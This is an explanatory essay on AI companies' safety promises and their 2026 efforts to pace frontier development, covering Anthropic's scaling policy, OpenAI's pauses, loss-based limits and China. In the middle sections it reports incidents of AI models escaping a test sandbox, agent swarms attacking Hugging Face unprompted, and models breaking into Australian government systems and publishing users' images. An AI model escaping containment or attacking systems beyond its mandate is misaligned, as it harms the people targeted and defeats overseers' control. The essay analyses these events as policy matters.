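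AI companies differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI's founder is one of the best-known people to have warned about AI, so a founder's fear doesn't guarantee a careful company. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers modify their models and add their own safeguards, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

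However, the grades don't measure how much more likely a catastrophe is at one company than at another. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, it hardly matters who builds it.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that to have influence it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. One reason to be at the cutting edge is that researchers learn more about dangerous behavior by studying models capable of it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

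This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to advanced models, but a weaker one for racing to build them. If researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, being at the frontier until then also did little for safety. Anthropic's founders could answer that nobody else would have given them access, and that they needed years of practice to be ready for today's models.

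Staying at the frontier is also expensive. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's supply of AI chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Brockman was planning to add a for-profit company the following year. Investors in such a company expect a return, which gives it a reason to race unrelated to fear.

### What happened to the promises

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race and wrote in the charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. They expected to do this when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

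In principle, OpenAI's promise to help a safe rival that is ahead removes the reason to race, since the follower becomes the leader's partner. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was safe enough and to work out the terms case by case. A company founded out of distrust of its rivals is unlikely to judge one of them safe enough to help.

OpenAI's clause about when it would stop competing has had no visible effect. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited it as a protection against racing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and asked Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. Amodei has repeatedly said that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). If OpenAI had believed him and considered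 Anthropic careful, it would have had grounds to stop competing.

In new principles published in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the promise to step aside and noted that it is a much larger force in the world than it used to be, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had already removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit.

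In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that also publishes the safety index, released the open letter that Musk signed. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but none of the leading companies agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet, so it would have given up little by pausing then. Google was training its Gemini model, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

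The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind didn't sign the letter, whereas the biologists' 1974 call for a moratorium was signed by people who could carry it out themselves. Musk, who did sign, was starting a company that needed time to catch up.

Two months later, all three did sign the statement on extinction risk organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Each now had public evidence that the others claimed to share its fear. Physicists in 1939 and the superpowers in 1946 had lacked such evidence. But the statement was one sentence long and contained nothing about whether a company should slow down or whether slowing down would help.

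### Safety policies with a pause built in

Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

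Anthropic hoped that this would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer instead of cutting corners to be faster. There is some evidence that it worked. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that some companies have built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring companies to publish such policies.

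Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit for AI companies adopting safety policies, but governments also pressed for them. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

Escape clauses also spread between companies. In 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a dangerous threshold, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in 2025. Conitzer's neighbors with the candles reason the same way. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still weaken all their promises.

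A race to the top also depends on somebody rewarding the safer company. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or make embarrassing mistakes, because they bear those losses themselves. They have much less reason to pay extra to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would also hit other companies' customers. Competition should therefore improve everyday reliability more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Employees may be a better source of pressure, since many AI researchers care about safety and can easily find another job.

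The time for testing got shorter, at least at OpenAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

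OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster, which is probably true. Companies now also release models more often, so each one differs less from the last. But people who worked on the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time, and faster tests can still miss a problem that takes two months to find.

Companies have also reversed some promises about military use. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but were seeking defense partnerships by 2026.

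### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause on its own. By then, no company had announced a pause under a policy of this kind.

1. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies didn't prove that the risk was high either.
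2. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so the thresholds had not prompted other companies and governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped.
3. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

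Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues risk reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts must review. According to TIME, it also retains a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

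That condition fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a pause by the leader does the most good. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and in a close race it can nearly always find a rival that seems about to catch up.

Uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it added the safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025. It could have treated a possible pause the same way. The real difficulty was that a pause would have been a far greater burden than the safeguards, which were manageable.

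In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some now thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and the faster race leads companies to weaken their commitments again. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could do now (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

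Anthropic did accept a large loss of business that same week to uphold a principle on another issue. It refused the Pentagon's demand that it lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### "Not a safe AI company"

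The Center for AI Safety publicly turned against Anthropic on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the center organized, the signers wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

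Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI. Some want to ban superhuman AI and others want to build it as fast as possible, so the statement isn't evidence that all of them fear a catastrophe. Some also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it. These ties don't make the charges false, and Anthropic's own documents confirm the charge about the pause.

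The charge about lobbying is more debatable. In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that weakened a California safety bill sponsored by the center's political arm, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that detailed rules would have been premature in those years because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, including California's 2025 law. In 2026, it proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would answer the complaint that competitors were racing ahead.

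Anthropic's general defense is still the race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". The critics' best reply is that the company has succeeded commercially without slowing the race. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

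When the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to ensure its systems were safe and said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued the money Anthropic had raised would make this easier.

Legal scholars interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) were less sure. An independent trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out that founders and employees could side with each other against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Anthropic's 5,300 employees own about $232 billion of its shares, so many of the people who would have to argue for a delay could lose a great deal of money if it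 happened.

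## AI companies' promises to slow down in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of AI companies, many of whom stood to lose money if development slowed, had already asked for the means to slow it. By July 29, 1,171 of them had signed the statement, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control.

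Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The statement's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They didn't ask any company to start pacing, so they gave up little by signing. The 2023 sentence on extinction only named a danger, but the signers of this statement also claimed that extra time might help and that competition kept each company from taking that time. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

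### September 12

On August 18, TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Eight days later, METR published its investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

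In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted a nearly pure statement of the prediction that awareness of the stakes leads to restraint: racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes." On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

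Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day, a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work. Only Altman's reply, reprinted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), promised anything specific, saying that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

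Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

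He had also come to think that extra time would help, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thought that even an extra year or two from a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk. So he had changed his mind about both the size of the danger and whether restraint would help. Public warnings rarely address the second question.

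The attack was close to what David Tan calls a warning shot. In his model, a warning shot does not slow a race unless governments change the payoffs. Within weeks of METR's report, the heads of four rival companies had said they wanted to slow down, and each knew the others had said it. That is more than one would expect from Tan's model, although agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to slowing down.

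### What Amodei proposed

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier lab. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents, and check that the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same step as the remedy for hidden capabilities.

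Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator that a company invites in can embarrass the company but can't fine it.

It may not be able to tell the public much, either. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it unusual access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

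Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures should change if a company is really slowing down, and Anthropic writes that it would expect them to change if the industry coordinated.

In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China. He ranked these agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would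 limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show how much research an AI system is doing in a data center.

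On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and said the government should be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. He also replaced the speed limit with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models.

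### What the companies gave up

Words are a poor guide to restraint, so the table sets the companies' main actions in the second half of 2026 side by side.

| Date | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| By August 18 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| September 12 | OpenAI | Said it would not sell shares to the public this year |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Suspended training, evaluation and tool use of its most powerful models |
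| September 29 | OpenAI | Released a new model |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 19 | Anthropic | Began trading on the stock market after raising about $81 billion |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced that it had delayed training its next model |

OpenAI's September suspension of training was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gotten into four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The suspension reportedly lasted 11 days. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

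The suspension probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since a company that stops training loses time to its rivals. But OpenAI could still sell its finished models, and four days into the suspension it released a new one classed as "critical" for cybersecurity.

The cause of the pauses also makes them weak evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe restrains companies, because the losses at stake were mostly private. OpenAI's models were breaking into government computers and exposing customers' pictures. A company would stop that to avoid lawsuits and lost customers even if it cared nothing about the rest of the world.

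Altman said OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale means forgoing money, or at least getting it later, but doesn't in itself slow the development of any model. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company without enough chips to serve its customers gives up less by training more slowly.

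Anthropic's delay is better evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

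Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, if the other American companies also waited and China did not, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much extra time such measures would give everyone. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. This gains more time, provided that it applies to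 the leading company's models from now on.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the pretraining delay also measures how much later powerful AI would arrive, and postponing it was not Anthropic's main goal. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives no later.

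Meanwhile, AI was speeding up AI research, which METR assessed in November, and faster research makes a short pause matter less. If a company improved its models twice as fast as before but stopped completely for six weeks in every half-year, it would still make as much progress in the remaining 20 weeks as it used to make in 40. Amodei wrote in September that progress under the plan would "still seem fast", and so far it has.

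It is hard to say whether fear caused Anthropic's delay. The order of events fits that explanation, since Amodei became more worried over the summer, said so in September, and by November had accepted the delay despite its drawbacks. The company had also just sold its shares, so it was under less pressure to impress new investors. But more than 1,000 people had signed a statement calling it unsafe less than two weeks before the announcement, and the midterm elections had brought in a Congress more likely to regulate AI. A company might well have taken the same step to protect its reputation.

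### Whether to limit capability or speed

Rivals who want to slow down together need to agree on what they are limiting. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the companies would struggle to agree on one.

Pachocki put forward a measure on November 22. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that many people in the industry were uneasy at the time, after AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and METR had reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Pachocki's essay proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining. The usual form is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

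loss = the average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct fragment)

A model's loss falls as it predicts text better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct fragment of text rose from 37 to 47 percent. The measure needs to be precise partly because this improvement seems small.

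Pachocki proposed that each company agree not to go below a certain loss until its ability to monitor AI behavior reached a milestone. He published OpenAI's record to encourage the others, though he admitted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage and called the loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

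Altman and Brockman built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because the essay leaves the thresholds and safeguards to be defined later and names nobody outside the companies to check them.

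Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the proposal but didn't think a limit should rest on loss alone. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can make it far more capable without changing its loss. The figures below, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare four OpenAI models by their loss and their score on Anthropic's capability index.

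| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that companies could change their loss by adjusting the training data or the test format, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so companies' results can't be compared directly. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

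Kaplan's table is strong evidence against using loss by itself. But the more parts a composite measure has, the more rivals have to argue about. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on even one number, how many inspections to allow. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would at least give inspectors something physical to count.

Whether companies limit capability or speed also affects who gains. If all companies must stop at the same capability level, the followers catch up while the leader waits. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, slows everyone by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Companies that are ahead should therefore find a speed limit easier to accept, as should an American government that wants to stay ahead of China. But a company that expects to lose its lead under a capability limit also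 has less reason to race for that lead, as in Tan's model when the follower gets a share of the prize.

### What about China?

The usual objection to these plans is that China would keep going. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others in Silicon Valley argued on September 12 that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Trump also pushed back against the companies' proposals, according to ABC News, and his administration had called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Leopold Aschenbrenner has warned that a lag of months could become permanent. If he is right, even a modest slowdown would be dangerous.

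The objection limits how far to slow down but doesn't rule out slowing down. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" some of it to get safety right. Amodei similarly wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

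Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they used their entire lead for safety work, they would usually fall short, so they would need either a larger lead or an agreement with China.

Amodei supports both safety talks with China and stricter controls on exports of AI chips, which would slow Chinese companies. These aims conflict, because China is being asked to trust a country that is trying to keep it behind. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. But American negotiators may need something to trade, and looser controls are one of the few things China clearly wants.

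The American lead over China may not be fixed, either. Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower progress in the United States might slow them down too, though nobody knows by how much.

Lifland thinks that aligning superintelligent AI will take many years, so he would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes a year, the American lead might be almost long enough, but if it takes ten years, a deal with China is the only way to get that time.

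*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also show why racing is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the technology, and the winning government would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. The paper concludes that the rival countries face a trust problem like the stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma.

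Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that winning the race may bring fewer benefits than its advocates think. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others, and they argue that cooperation could deliver most of the benefits at much less risk.

Both papers argue convincingly that a race is dangerous, but they are less useful to a government that believes its rival will race regardless. In a stag hunt, cooperating is a bad choice for a player who expects the other to defect. An American president who fully agreed with *The Manhattan Trap* would still want to know what Xi Jinping believes.

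Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's official position favors both international rules and faster adoption, with ambitious targets for using AI throughout the economy, and it opposes the American chip controls. None of this amounts to an offer to slow down. Berkowitz wrote after September 12 that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment".

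The two governments have taken one small step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced work on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, this one could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either side to limit its AI development.

### Competition law and self-interest

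An agreement among American AI companies to slow down could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. There is good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

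A company can legally slow down by itself, however, and let in evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Both are probably right, because they are talking about different things. Pachocki proposes avoiding the problem by having each company adopt the common limits individually, although a court can infer an agreement from what companies do. The Justice Department could remove much of the doubt by approving a plan in advance, as it did for the makers of antibody treatments in 2020.

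Critics suspect the companies want an agreement for their own benefit. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the companies may be sincere, but points out that the leading labs would benefit from time to catch up with the consequences of their own rapid progress. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

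Karpf noted in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top, pushes other companies into both races. He adds that the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low, and that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This concession is awkward because his main reason for staying at the front is that a leader has more influence.

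However, some of Amodei's proposals go against what a company seeking only protection would normally want. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, but his rules would apply to frontier labs, which are already spending billions.

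Sacks's dare is a fairer test of the companies than any argument about their motives. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training 13 days later, though only after its models had misbehaved. Anthropic took 11 weeks to announce a delay. It still maintained, as it had earlier in the year, that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.
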